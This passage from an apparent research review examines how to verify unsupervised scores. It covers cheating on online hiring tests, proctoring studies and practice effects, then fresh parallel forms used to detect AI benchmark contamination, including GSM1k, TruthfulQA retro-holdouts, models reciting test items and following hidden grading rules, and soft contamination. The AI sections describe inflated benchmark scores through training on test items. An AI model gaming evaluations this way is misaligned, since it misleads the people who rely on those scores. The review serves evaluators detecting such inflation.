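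The size of the delay is also consistent with lower ability. In the model, each unit of lower ability adds about 3.5 seconds per item, and the flagged candidates' final ability was 1.49 units below their online score. That predicts a delay of 5.2 seconds, close to the 5.78 observed. If the candidates had scored badly because they rushed or didn't care, they would have been faster than expected. But an honest candidate who was nervous or tired might also have been slow. Response times therefore support the conclusion that these candidates found the supervised items difficult, but they don't show how the candidates got their online scores.

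Response times have been less useful elsewhere. According to Aguado and colleagues, Wright and colleagues looked at time per item and the numbers of items answered and skipped, but found no pattern that held in both samples. The Spanish retest was better suited to this kind of check because it based the difficulty of the items on the candidate's own online score.

The Spanish company probably missed some cheats too, because the Z-test often misses people who gained only a little. Aguado and colleagues therefore regard 13.84% as a lower limit. This holds as long as the missed cheats outnumber the honest people flagged, which is likely here because so few of the flags can be due to chance.

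### Why the Spanish rate was higher

Aguado and colleagues suggest that the lack of warning may be one cause of the high rate. The Spanish candidates had no reason to expect a second test and were not told about the consequences of cheating. The Dutch applicants knew that a retest was possible, and the Z-test flagged only a third as many of them at the same threshold. But the two programmes also differed in the test, the country and some details of method.

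The method explains little of this difference. The Spanish cap on standard errors makes flags more likely, but a cap would not have changed the results in the 20 cases Schakel lists, because all their standard errors are 0.6 or lower. The Dutch retest also had about twice as many items as the Spanish one, so it should have been better at catching cheats. The method may matter more in comparisons with the British programme and with Nye and colleagues' applicants, since those studies used a different calculation.

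The content of the test is a more serious alternative explanation. A candidate can look up a point of English grammar or ask anyone who speaks the language well, but abstract puzzles are harder to look up and require a helper who is good at them. The Norwegian results count somewhat against this explanation. One of the home tests covered similarities between words, and Norrøne and Nordmo found no inflation on it either, although they considered its answers moderately easy to search for. However, this was only one test, and it did not cover grammar, so it is limited evidence about grammar tests.

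Spanish candidates may also have had an unusual reason to cheat on this test. Aguado and colleagues note that many Spanish employers require good English for jobs where candidates know they won't need it. Somebody who fakes an English score may therefore worry less about coping with the job than somebody who fakes a reasoning score. This explanation depends partly on the local job market, so the Spanish rate may not apply to an English test in another country.

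The lack of warning is probably part of the explanation, since people have less reason not to cheat when they expect no check. The size of its effect is unknown because no two of these programmes differ only in the warning. An employer could measure it by warning a random half of its applicants and retesting everyone who passes. Until somebody does this, the low rates in programmes that announce their retests don't show that unsupervised scores could be trusted without a retest.

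### People who never take the retest

Employers that use a retest to confirm a passing score have no retest records for people who failed the first test. Their records make cheating look more common than it is among all applicants, because cheats are more likely to pass the first test. If 50 of 1,000 applicants cheat, and 80% of the cheats and 25% of the honest applicants pass, the retest includes 40 cheats and about 238 honest people. Cheats are then about 14% of those retested, compared with 5% of all applicants.

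In the Spanish data, the 132 flagged candidates were 13.84% of those retested, but only 3.8% of the 3,486 who took the online test. Neither percentage is the share of all candidates who cheated, because some may have cheated and still failed, and others may have cheated too little for the Z-test to detect.

Applicants who cheated on the first test may also withdraw when invited to a supervised retest, leaving no second score to compare. Their withdrawal is good for the employer, but it means the flag rate can be low even when many applicants cheated. Employers could at least count the withdrawals and check whether high scorers withdraw more often after learning about the retest.

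The US armed forces' at-home entrance test, PiCAT, has a similar gap. According to Official ASVAB's *PiCAT*, only applicants whose home scores suggest they may be eligible have to take the supervised verification test. The armed forces also require a confirmation test when an applicant's score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test rises by 20 points or more from the previous attempt (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025). This rule can catch someone who fails honestly and then cheats on the next attempt. In its audit, the Inspector General found that the Army applied less restrictive testing standards to trainees on one of its preparatory courses.

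For those who do take a retest, an employer can estimate the share of cheats from the flag rate. The flags come from cheats whom the test catches and honest people whom it flags by mistake, so:

share of cheats = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (power − false positive rate)

The table applies this to the three programmes with Z-test results at the 1% threshold, assuming a power of 65%. It compares the nominal false positive rate with the 2.6% from the earlier example of regression to the mean.

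| Programme | Flagged | Estimated cheats, 1% false positives | Estimated cheats, 2.6% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantrowitz and Dainis | 1.8% | 1% | 0% |
| Schakel | 4.5% | 5% | 3% |
| Aguado and colleagues | 13.8% | 20% | 18% |

When the flag rate is low, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed false positive rate. The lowest flag rate in the table is compatible with no cheating, while the Spanish estimate hardly changes with the assumed rate. The test's power is also uncertain. If most cheats gained only a little, the test would catch fewer of them than assumed, and the true shares would be higher than estimated. The formula also counts as cheats people who scored higher at home for an innocent reason, such as a quieter room.

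These estimates bear on the dispute over whether cheating matters to employers. Schakel describes simulations in which Weiner, Knapp and Hogan found that cheating has a negligible effect on selection if fewer than 10% of candidates cheat, cheating raises their scores by less than one standard deviation, and the cutoff is low or average. The Dutch programme may have met the first condition. The Spanish one probably met none, because the company required a high level of English and the flagged candidates had gained more than one standard deviation on average. In the worst simulated cases, selection errors rose to 40%.

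Weiner also estimated how much an employer loses when 5% of candidates cheat, assuming a starting salary of €25,000 and a 40% difference between top and average performance. The loss was €10,000 per 100 candidates if cheats gained one standard deviation and €18,000 if they gained two. An employer could compare these amounts with the cost of supervising a half-hour retest for the same candidates.

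Most of these records also date from before chatbots, which applicants can now use to inflate their scores, as Hickman and colleagues warn in *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests* (2024). The Dutch data are from 2011 and the Spanish data from 2012 and 2013, when an applicant who wanted help with a reasoning test had to find an able friend who was free to sit with them or take the test for them. The low rates on reasoning tests may partly reflect how hard that help was to get, so employers shouldn't rely on them now without new retests.

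## Experiments and meta-analyses on supervision

Researchers come closer to isolating the effect of supervision when they give the same test to comparable people with and without a proctor. On average, people score slightly higher without a proctor, mainly on tests whose answers they can look up. Hiring records can't isolate the effect because hiring programmes also differ in their tests, their applicants and what they tell those applicants.

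*A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) combined 109 comparisons from 49 studies with 100,434 participants. Scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher without a proctor (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.31). A gain of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 58th.

*Influence of Proctored Remote Versus Onsite Assessment on Candidate Scores, Assessment Types* (Campion, Campion and Strah, 2025) gives the difference as 0.27 in high-stakes settings. But Scherrer and colleagues report that stakes had no significant effect in the meta-analysis, so the higher figure may be due to chance. The only factor that made a significant difference was whether people could find the answers online. Countermeasures against cheating and the choice between paper and computer did not.

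Steger and colleagues attribute the higher scores to cheating, but also suggest that people may be less anxious without a proctor. The difference matters to an employer. If every applicant gains 0.2 standard deviations from being calmer at home, their ranking stays the same. If a tenth of them cheat and gain two standard deviations each, the average gain is also 0.2, but some weak applicants end up near the top.

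Test-takers' ranking does seem to change with supervision. In five of the studies, with 1,280 participants, the correlation between proctored and unproctored scores was 0.58. Two tests with a reliability of 0.8 would correlate at about 0.8 if supervision had no effect. If a tenth of people cheated on the unproctored test and gained two standard deviations regardless of their ability, the correlation would drop to about 0.69. The confidence interval for the measured correlation is 0.38 to 0.78, which is compatible with this amount of cheating, but also with much more or less.

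### Answers that people can look up

In a 2014 experiment, Karim and colleagues gave American adults two online ability tests, one with answers that were easy to find on the internet and one made up of pattern puzzles. They randomly assigned participants to webcam recording or an honour code. Scherrer and colleagues report that the honour-code group did better on the searchable test but not on the puzzles. A general difference in ability or effort between the groups should have affected both tests, so help from the internet is the more likely explanation.

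However, the experiment has a serious weakness, because only 295 of the 582 people assigned to a group provided complete data. If the webcam drove away people who had planned to cheat, the remaining groups were no longer comparable. The researchers also ran three significance tests, and a positive result among them would not have survived the usual correction for multiple testing.

Other studies show a similar contrast between searchable and unsearchable tests. Scherrer and colleagues reviewed 14 studies since 2018, mostly of university exams, and nine of them found higher scores without a proctor. They also reviewed nine studies of intelligence tests, most of which used reasoning questions. Five found no difference, three had mixed results, and one found higher scores under supervision.

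Students may also get better at cheating over time. *Learning to cheat* followed 510 students through five proctored and four unproctored exams in a programming course. On average, they scored 3.32 percentage points higher on the unproctored exams, but the advantage grew from about zero at the start of the semester to about seven points at the end. An experiment with a single test can't detect this kind of learning. Job applicants who take online tests for many employers might have similar opportunities to learn.

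Steger, Schroeders and Wilhelm (2020), in *Caught in the Act*, gave 315 people a knowledge test online and then tested them again in a supervised laboratory, which is essentially a verification retest. Data from the online test and records of how people behaved while taking it predicted who had cheated, but self-reports of honesty did not.

### Filming people during a test

Scherrer and colleagues ran an experiment in 2025 using a long intelligence test with sections on reasoning, memory, speed and producing ideas. They recruited adults in Germany through an online platform and randomly assigned those who agreed to be filmed by webcam to a filmed group of 74 or an unfilmed group of 75. A third group of 77 people who had refused filming took the test without it. Everyone received the same payment regardless of score, so participants had little to gain by cheating.

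Filming had no significant effect on scores overall, but its effect differed between types of task. Compared with the filmed group, the randomly assigned unfilmed group scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher on memory and about a third of a standard deviation lower on reasoning and speed. None of these differences was significant on its own. The pattern would make sense if some people took notes during the memory tasks and the camera made others try harder. The groups also differed by chance, with university degrees held by 46% of the filmed group and 21% of the randomly assigned unfilmed group, but the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for education and employment.

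The experiment was too small to rule out the average effect that Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs found. With about 75 people per group, a true difference of 0.20 standard deviations would reach significance only about 23% of the time. A lack of significance is therefore weak evidence that filming makes no difference.

The recordings showed three of the 74 filmed participants (4%) cheating by photographing the screen, writing notes or using a phone to solve tasks. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 11%. The rate also comes from people who knew a camera was on, and the researchers had no recordings of the other groups for comparison. They didn't record participants' screens, so they could have missed someone who searched for answers in another window.

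### When a proctor doesn't reduce cheating

Some experiments have found more cheating under supervision. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of Unproctored vs. Teacher-Proctored Exams in Reducing Students’ Cheating*, conducted four field experiments with about 700 university students in total, randomly assigning them to take an exam with or without a teacher as proctor. Cheating was more common with a proctor in all four. King (2024), in *OISE co-led research challenges long-held assumptions about exam supervision and academic integrity*, reports cheating rates as low as 7.9% without a proctor, compared with 22.7% with one.

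Reminders about academic integrity reduced cheating in both proctored and unproctored exams. Earlier studies led by Zhao had found the same, according to OISE, the University of Toronto's education institute. Without reminders, 68% of students cheated with a proctor and 52% without one. With reminders, the rates fell to 55% and 24%. The large differences between the earlier and later studies suggest that none of these percentages is a good estimate of how often people cheat in general.

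The researchers attribute the lower cheating rates in unproctored exams to trust. That explanation may not carry over to job applicants, who have no relationship with the employer yet and compete with strangers for a limited number of jobs. The experiments also counted acts of cheating, which don't always raise a student's score because a copied answer can be wrong. They didn't compare scores, so they don't show that unproctored scores were more accurate.

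*Effects of Trust and Threat Messaging on Academic Cheating* describes a field study of 296 students in four university classes that found the opposite. Students cheated significantly more in unproctored exams than in a proctored one. One class took the proctored exam, and the other three took different versions of an unproctored exam, including one in which students heard beforehand that their teachers trusted them. Each class took only one type of exam, so differences between the classes might explain the result.

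Together, these studies suggest that a proctor's presence doesn't always prevent cheating. A teacher at the front of the room, for example, may not notice a student copying an answer.

### Remote proctoring and test centres

A supervised retest would be much cheaper if applicants could take it at home in front of a camera. Campion and colleagues compared 902 candidates whom administrators watched over a camera with 891 whom the same organisation tested on site during the same period. Both groups took the same cognitive ability tests, case exercises and structured interviews. After allowing for the type of job, the researchers found no difference on the ability tests or the case exercises, although they had expected distractions at home to lower ability scores. Remote candidates did better in the interviews, which raised the overall pass rate by 5%.

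The groups were large enough to reveal a difference in average ability scores of about 0.1 standard deviations or more, but not the effect of a few people cheating. If 5% of the remote candidates had each gained one standard deviation, their group's average would have risen by only 0.05 standard deviations. The comparison also assumes that the two groups were equally able, since different people took each version.

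Medical testing provides similar evidence. *Effect of Remote Proctoring of the Orthopaedic In-training Examination on Scores* compared trainee surgeons whom the pandemic had split into remote and in-person groups in 2020, and found no difference between their scores. A live remote proctor therefore seems to produce about the same average scores as a test centre, at least when test-takers can't easily hide a source of help from the camera.

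### Practice effects and a gap of zero

In a retest, unlike in most of these experiments, the same person takes both tests, so a practice effect can hide inflation in the first score. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 107 samples with 134,436 participants and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations on cognitive ability tests. The gain was larger when people took the identical test again or received coaching.

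*If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again* (Schleicher, Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2010) reports that a gain of 0.26 standard deviations on a second test moves an average applicant from the 50th percentile to the 60th, and that a third attempt takes them to the 71st. But 84% of the studies behind these figures came from education rather than employment. Other meta-analyses have put the gain from the first test to the second between 0.23 and 0.42 standard deviations.

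Real applicants can gain more from retesting. *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* reports that people who repeated a selection process improved by half a standard deviation on its cognitive ability test and a third of a standard deviation on its knowledge test. However, people who repeat a test after failing have often been unlucky the first time, so regression to the mean probably accounts for part of their improvement. They may also have studied in between, unlike an applicant who is retested a few days after the online test.

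The effect of practice on the average gap between the two scores is easy to calculate:

average gap = score inflation + regression to the mean − practice effect

Suppose unproctored scores are inflated by 0.20 standard deviations, the average that Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs found, and practice adds 0.26 to the retest. If regression to the mean is negligible, the average score rises by 0.06 at the retest despite the inflation. If the average score did not change, inflation would be 0.26, which could come from 13% of applicants each gaining two standard deviations on the unproctored test. If regression also lowered the retest average by 0.10, inflation would be 0.16, which corresponds to 8% of applicants gaining the same amount.

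*Setting Doesn't Matter Much* reviewed studies of a different question, whether people do better when tested individually or in a group. Studies that compared different people found an advantage of 0.193 standard deviations for individual testing. The average over all studies, including those that tested the same people twice, was 0.085 and not significant. The researchers think practice probably hid the effect in the studies with repeated tests.

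The gain from practice varies, so an employer can't correct for it by adding 0.26 to every gap. Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, analysed 174 samples with 153,185 participants and found that the gain depends on the type of task, the similarity of the two test forms, the time between tests and the person's age. Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026), in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, observe that earlier research has mostly looked at general ability scores. A general figure may therefore be wrong for an employer's particular test.

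The gain may also depend on ability. Schleicher and colleagues cite a 1984 analysis in which people of low, medium and high ability improved by 0.17, 0.40 and 0.80 standard deviations. If able applicants do gain more, correcting for the average practice effect will correct too little for honest high scorers who are retested. Cheats whose true ability is low would gain less from practice than honest applicants with the same online score. An employer that knew how much honest high scorers usually gain could therefore suspect someone whose score stayed the same.

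Letting everyone practise before the first test that counts can reduce the problem. Scharfen and colleagues found no further gains after the third test. If applicants took two practice tests, the online test would be their third and the supervised retest their fourth, so practice should add little to the retest score. A zero gap is easier to interpret for an AI model, which normally has no practice effect.

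### Why hiring programmes may find almost nothing

Practice and differences in test content help explain why the average advantage in the meta-analysis is 0.20 while hiring records show almost no inflation. The meta-analysis covers many educational tests with searchable answers, while the British, Dutch and Norwegian programmes mostly tested reasoning. The effect on a reasoning test can be close to zero even if the average across all the tests is 0.20.

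Flag rates also depend on how inflation is spread among applicants, because the Z-test flags large individual gaps. The table shows three groups with the same average inflation of 0.20 standard deviations. It assumes a ten-item retest with a combined standard error of 0.65, as in the earlier example, and a 1% threshold.

| Who gains from the lack of supervision | Flagged, no practice effect | Flagged, practice effect of 0.26 |
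|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 0.2 | 2% | 1% |
| 20% gain 1, the rest nothing | 5% | 3% |
| 10% gain 2, the rest nothing | 9% | 7% |

A programme could therefore have average inflation of 0.20 and still flag only 1% of its applicants, the same share it would flag if everyone were honest and practice had no effect. The low rates in the British programme could fit the first row of the table. The Spanish rate of nearly 14% is too high to fit any row, which suggests that more people cheated, that they gained more, or both.

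### Chatbots as helpers

The studies in the meta-analysis, like most of the hiring records, predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A search engine was of little use then if nobody had published the answer, but a chatbot can work out answers to new questions, so replacing leaked questions no longer protects an unproctored test.

University exams give some idea of how supervision changes scores. Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, compared the supervised and unsupervised exam scores of nearly 2,000 students in spring 2020 and found that they were highly correlated. Newton (2023), in *The validity of unproctored online exams is undermined by cheating*, replied that such exams are inherently insecure. A high correlation doesn't rule out cheating that raises everyone's score by a similar amount. Chan and Ahn also acknowledge that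 the data are old, and *Researchers find little evidence of cheating with online, unsupervised exams* (2023) notes that the students didn't have access to ChatGPT.

*Unmonitored Online Exams*, a later comparison, had a very different result. It describes two sections of a course that took identical in-person exams during the semester but different types of final. In spring 2022, 153 students took the final in person. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, 160 took it online without monitoring. The online scores were significantly higher and correlated only weakly with the earlier in-person exams, whereas the in-person final correlated strongly with them. But the course had no unmonitored final before ChatGPT's release, so the study can't separate the effect of chatbots from that of ordinary cheating.

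According to Campion and colleagues' summary, an early study by Hickman and colleagues in 2024 found that ChatGPT did well on verbal ability tests but not necessarily on quantitative ones. Employers can no longer rely on that difference, because current models solve far harder mathematical problems than those in a hiring test. Other early studies found that chatbots slightly raised scores on tests of judgement in workplace situations and raised them considerably in recorded video interviews. Campion and colleagues conclude that unproctored tests may now be inadvisable for any high-stakes decision.

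Searchability is therefore too narrow a measure of how vulnerable a test is to cheating. Scherrer and colleagues propose "cheatability", which also covers notes taken during a memory test and answers from a chatbot. They consider simple speed tests hard to cheat on, because asking for help takes longer than answering. They also think figure puzzles are fairly safe because they are difficult to describe to a helper, but an applicant can send a chatbot a photo of the puzzle.

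Chatbots should make some cheaters easier to catch at a supervised retest. If a chatbot scores two standard deviations above the average applicant, someone of average ability who copies its answers gains two standard deviations. In simulations by Aguado and colleagues, the retest usually detected gains of that size. An applicant who is already 1.5 standard deviations above average gains only 0.5, which a short retest would probably miss.

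However, the retest can't undo the harm to honest applicants whom cheats have displaced. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them copy a chatbot's answers, and the employer retests the top 200. If all 100 cheats score high enough, they take half the places. Even a retest that caught every cheat would still leave out the 100 honest applicants they displaced. The employer could invite the next people on the list, but the extra supervised tests would reduce the savings from testing online.

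The supervised retest has to exclude chatbots too. One participant in the German experiment photographed the screen with a phone that was visible on the monitoring camera only when it rose briefly above the desk. A remote proctor could easily miss this, while staff at a test centre can collect phones before the test begins.

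## Fresh copies of public AI benchmarks

An evaluator who suspects that a model has seen a public benchmark can write a parallel form, a new set of items of the same kind and difficulty, then give both sets to the same models and compare the scores. A model that memorised the public answers should do worse on the new set. The hard part is making the new items as difficult as the old ones.

In a controlled test, *CoEval* (2026) trained a small open model to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then answered all 200 correctly and outranked the stronger GPT-4o mini, which scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, GPT-4o mini led with 81% to the small model's 74%. Contamination is usually less complete, so real gaps between public and fresh scores tend to be smaller than the small model's 26-point drop and easier to confuse with a difference in difficulty between the two question sets.

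### Lower scores in the same order

An influential early example comes from image recognition. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs, and by 2019 researchers had spent almost ten years tuning programs to classify them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set for each collection by drawing new photographs from the original sources and labelling them with the original process and instructions.

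Every classifier did worse on the new photographs, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking hardly changed, and the best CIFAR-10 classifiers lost the least. The top classifier's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker one's fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest classifiers, which had the most tuning, should have lost the most.

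Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts:

drop = tuning to the old test set + difference in difficulty + chance

Chance can't explain the drop in scores, because the margin of error with 10,000 new ImageNet photographs is only about one point. Tuning models to the original test doesn't explain it either, because the models kept nearly the same ranking on the new photographs. The remaining explanation is that the new photographs were harder, and the researchers reproduced the original ImageNet scores almost exactly when they used only the easiest photographs they had collected.

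The ranking is weaker evidence against tuning than it looks, because harder items usually lower a strong classifier's score less than a weak one's. Under a simple item response model, an increase in difficulty that lowers the weaker CIFAR-10 classifier's score from 85.6% to 73.1% would lower the top one's from 98.4% to about 96.6%. The top classifier scored 95.5%, so tuning may have contributed about a point. Most of the drop still comes from harder photographs. Researchers can therefore follow the original procedure carefully and still find an 11-point gap without any contamination.

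### GSM1k

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) applied the same design to language models. It introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modeled on GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. People wrote all of the new problems without help from a language model.

The researchers matched the two sets on several features. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems that needed a certain number of steps and wrote a new one that needed the same number. A second person then solved the problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. After a quality audit, 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems remained. The researchers removed another 170 so that the answers in the two sets would be similar in size, because models make more mistakes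 with large numbers.

To check that the new problems resembled GSM8k's, they showed people one new problem among four from GSM8k and paid them for picking it out. People succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% by chance. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, just short of significance even at the one-sided 5% level. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the new problem, they recognised it only about 2% of the time.

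Two sets can look alike and still differ in difficulty, so 14 other people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier, although with so few people the difference could easily be chance. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8k's release, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, also did about equally well on both sets. But they were far weaker than the models under test, which limits their usefulness for comparison.

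The largest drop was 8 points in Zhang and colleagues' published version and 13 points in their first preprint. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) still cites the 13-point figure. A fall from 80% to 72% is nearly five times its standard error with about 1,300 public test problems and 1,205 new ones, so chance can't explain the largest drops. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, which is stronger evidence than a single model's result.

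The most capable models of the time showed almost no gap, and some of Anthropic's Claude models did slightly better on the new set. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either the developers kept test problems out of the training data more carefully, or the models were good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

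A model that can solve 95% of fresh problems gains at most 5 points from knowing every public answer, so a small gap doesn't show that a strong model's training data were clean. A model with a large gap can still be capable. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model over 25 times its size.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test problems, since models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger gaps. The abstract reports 0.36 as the squared rank correlation, while the body of the paper reports it as the correlation itself. The second reading is more consistent with Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, which was 0.29. On that reading, memorisation as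 measured here accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranking by gap.

Some models didn't fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the test problems relatively low probability. The Llemma models assigned them high probability and had almost no gap, even though their training data contained a few GSM8k problems. Developers can inflate a score without leaking any items, for example by training on similar problems or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that a gap may reflect imperfect matching or a model's reliance on GSM8k's usual phrasing, and that scores alone can't separate these causes from memorisation.

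An evaluator who tests many models will also find some gaps by chance. With 12 honest models and a 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false flag is about 46%. *MathConstruct* (2025) compared 12 models' scores on hard mathematics problems with their scores on reworded versions and found a gap only for OpenAI's o1-mini, of 4.0 points with a margin of 3.6. That gap was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

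### Statistical tests of a match

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set formal conditions for a fresh copy. They call such a copy a retro-holdout, because it does the job of held-out items although somebody writes it after the benchmark's release. They copied part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The copy had to pass four tests:

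- **Difficulty:** Models from before TruthfulQA's release do about equally well on both sets.
- **Human judgement:** People who see two original questions and one new one can't pick out the new one more often than chance.
- **Machine classification:** A language model trained to tell the sets apart does no better than chance on questions it hasn't seen.
- **Similarity of meaning:** The new questions resemble one another about as much as the original ones do.

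People found the new question 31.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance, and the classifier was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then tested 20 models, some of which scored as much as 16 points lower on the copy than on the original. GPT-3.5 lost 13.1 points and GPT-4 lost 11.1.

Passing these tests means only that the researchers found no significant difference, which is more likely when there is little data. The older models' scores on the two sets differed by 1.2 to 3.3 points, with margins of error of up to 8 points, so the copy could be a few points harder and still pass. That difference is too small to explain the largest gaps but could explain some of the smaller ones. The older models were also weaker than those under test, so the researchers had to help them by showing them examples and allowing several answers.

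The score gaps also didn't match a direct sign of memorisation. In an earlier study, Deng and colleagues hid one wrong answer from each TruthfulQA question and asked models to supply the missing text. GPT-3.5 reproduced it exactly for 10% of the questions, GPT-4 for 12% and Mistral 7B for 15%, but GPT-3.5 had the largest score gap, followed by GPT-4 and then Mistral 7B. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a fresh copy and a memory test may measure different things.

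Some benchmarks are impossible to copy faithfully. For much of TruthfulQA, the creators kept only questions that a particular version of GPT-3 answered wrongly. That version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection, and Haimes and colleagues had to leave those questions out. Any benchmark whose creators filter items against a model will have the same problem once that model becomes unavailable.

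### Changed tasks and recited answers in 2026

The language models in those studies are now obsolete, but newer models also score lower when familiar tasks change. In October 2026, Lo and Lo published MaxxBench, which alters 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. An altered task might require lower-case file names or start from different code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested two recent Chinese models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

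The pass-rate formula gives a z of about 1.9 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Kimi. These figures probably understate the evidence, because comparing each altered task with its original would remove much of the variation between tasks. The cause of the drops is less clear. According to Epoch AI, a research group, DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were kept out of the public projects concerned, which limits contamination. The models' developers may have trained them on similar tasks, but the alterations may also have made the tasks harder. Results from equally capable models trained before DeepSWE's release would help distinguish these explanations.

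Some models' outputs give more direct evidence that they were trained on benchmark questions. Qin and colleagues studied base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to be assistants. After answering one benchmark question, some of these models wrote out others from the same benchmark, with the official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of the GSM8k test problems with their answers. It also reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, including a spelling mistake in one of them.

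The researchers recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. The lower score is a harsh estimate of ability, since a model could probably solve some of the memorised items without having seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for instance, fell from 100% to 3.7%. Recitation can prove that a leak happened, although a model that recites nothing may still have seen the test. A fresh copy gives a better estimate of how much the leak raised the score.

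The particular mistake a model makes on an altered task can also reveal memorisation. Schaeffer and Räuker reported in November 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro knew grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks. When they changed a task to contradict one of these rules, the model kept following the old rule. Greater difficulty would make a model fail more often, but wouldn't make it follow a rule it had never received. In a partial replication, Qin and colleagues found apparent hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, and in its predecessor's work on one.

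### Training that also helps on unseen items

A model can get an inflated score even on a perfectly matched set that no developer has seen, if it trained on many items of the same kind. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studied training examples that pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. Developers usually filter their data by looking for shared strings of text, which misses most such examples. The best standard method removed only 6.5% of the duplicates the researchers had found.

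Such duplicates are common. The researchers searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and of 76% of the problems in a set from Codeforces.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The half used in training represents a leaked public test, and the other half represents a retest from the same source. They did this with MBPP, MuSR (stories that require several steps of reasoning) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). The table shows the change from Olmo 3's score without this training, in percentage points.

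| Training data | Leaked half | Unseen half | Gap at a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | 0.6 |
| MuSR, rewritten | +19.8 | +20.2 | −0.4 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | 5.0 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | +2.3 | −0.7 | 3.0 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | 14.2 |
| MBPP, rewritten | +8.7 | +7.2 | 1.5 |

On MuSR, a retest would have found no gap and confirmed a score about 20 points above the model's previous level. It would have worked much better for exact copies of MBPP, where most of the gain was limited to the leaked items. The effect varies between benchmarks, and one way of rewriting the ZebraLogic puzzles lowered scores by more than 8 points on both halves. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo's original training data contained about half of that test.

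This training was far more concentrated than accidental contamination would be, so the researchers also tested a lower concentration. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with rewritten MuSR items, four for each of 125 test items. They estimated that duplicates of a typical MBPP item occur in Olmo's data at the same rate. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than copies trained on clean data.

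The amount of exposure to each item is realistic, but a large share of the training data, 5%, came from one benchmark. For Olmo 3, part of the difference also arose because the clean copy's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The two Qwen models don't have this problem, and they showed gains of about the same size.

Whether such a gain counts as inflation depends on what the score is meant to measure. The improvement is real for somebody who needs a model to solve MuSR-style stories, but if it stops at MuSR, the score is misleading as a measure of general reasoning. To test whether the improvement extended further, Spiesberger and colleagues gave the models a related benchmark of detective puzzles. Olmo's score there didn't rise, but it was only 28%, where guessing would give about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement. After training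 on rewritten MBPP items, Olmo rose from 55% to 67% on HumanEval, which looks more like real progress in programming.

These results limit every retest whose items come from the same source as the public test, because the gap contains only the inflation that the two sets don't share:

gap = inflation on public items − inflation on fresh items + difference in difficulty

A fresh copy that follows the original more closely is a better match in difficulty, but it is also likely to share more of the inflation. GSM1k's writers worked from examples of GSM8k, and Haimes and colleagues recommend basing each new question on an original one. If their difficulty matches are good, the inflation is at least as large as the gaps in these studies. Shared inflation could also explain why the best models showed no gap on GSM1k.

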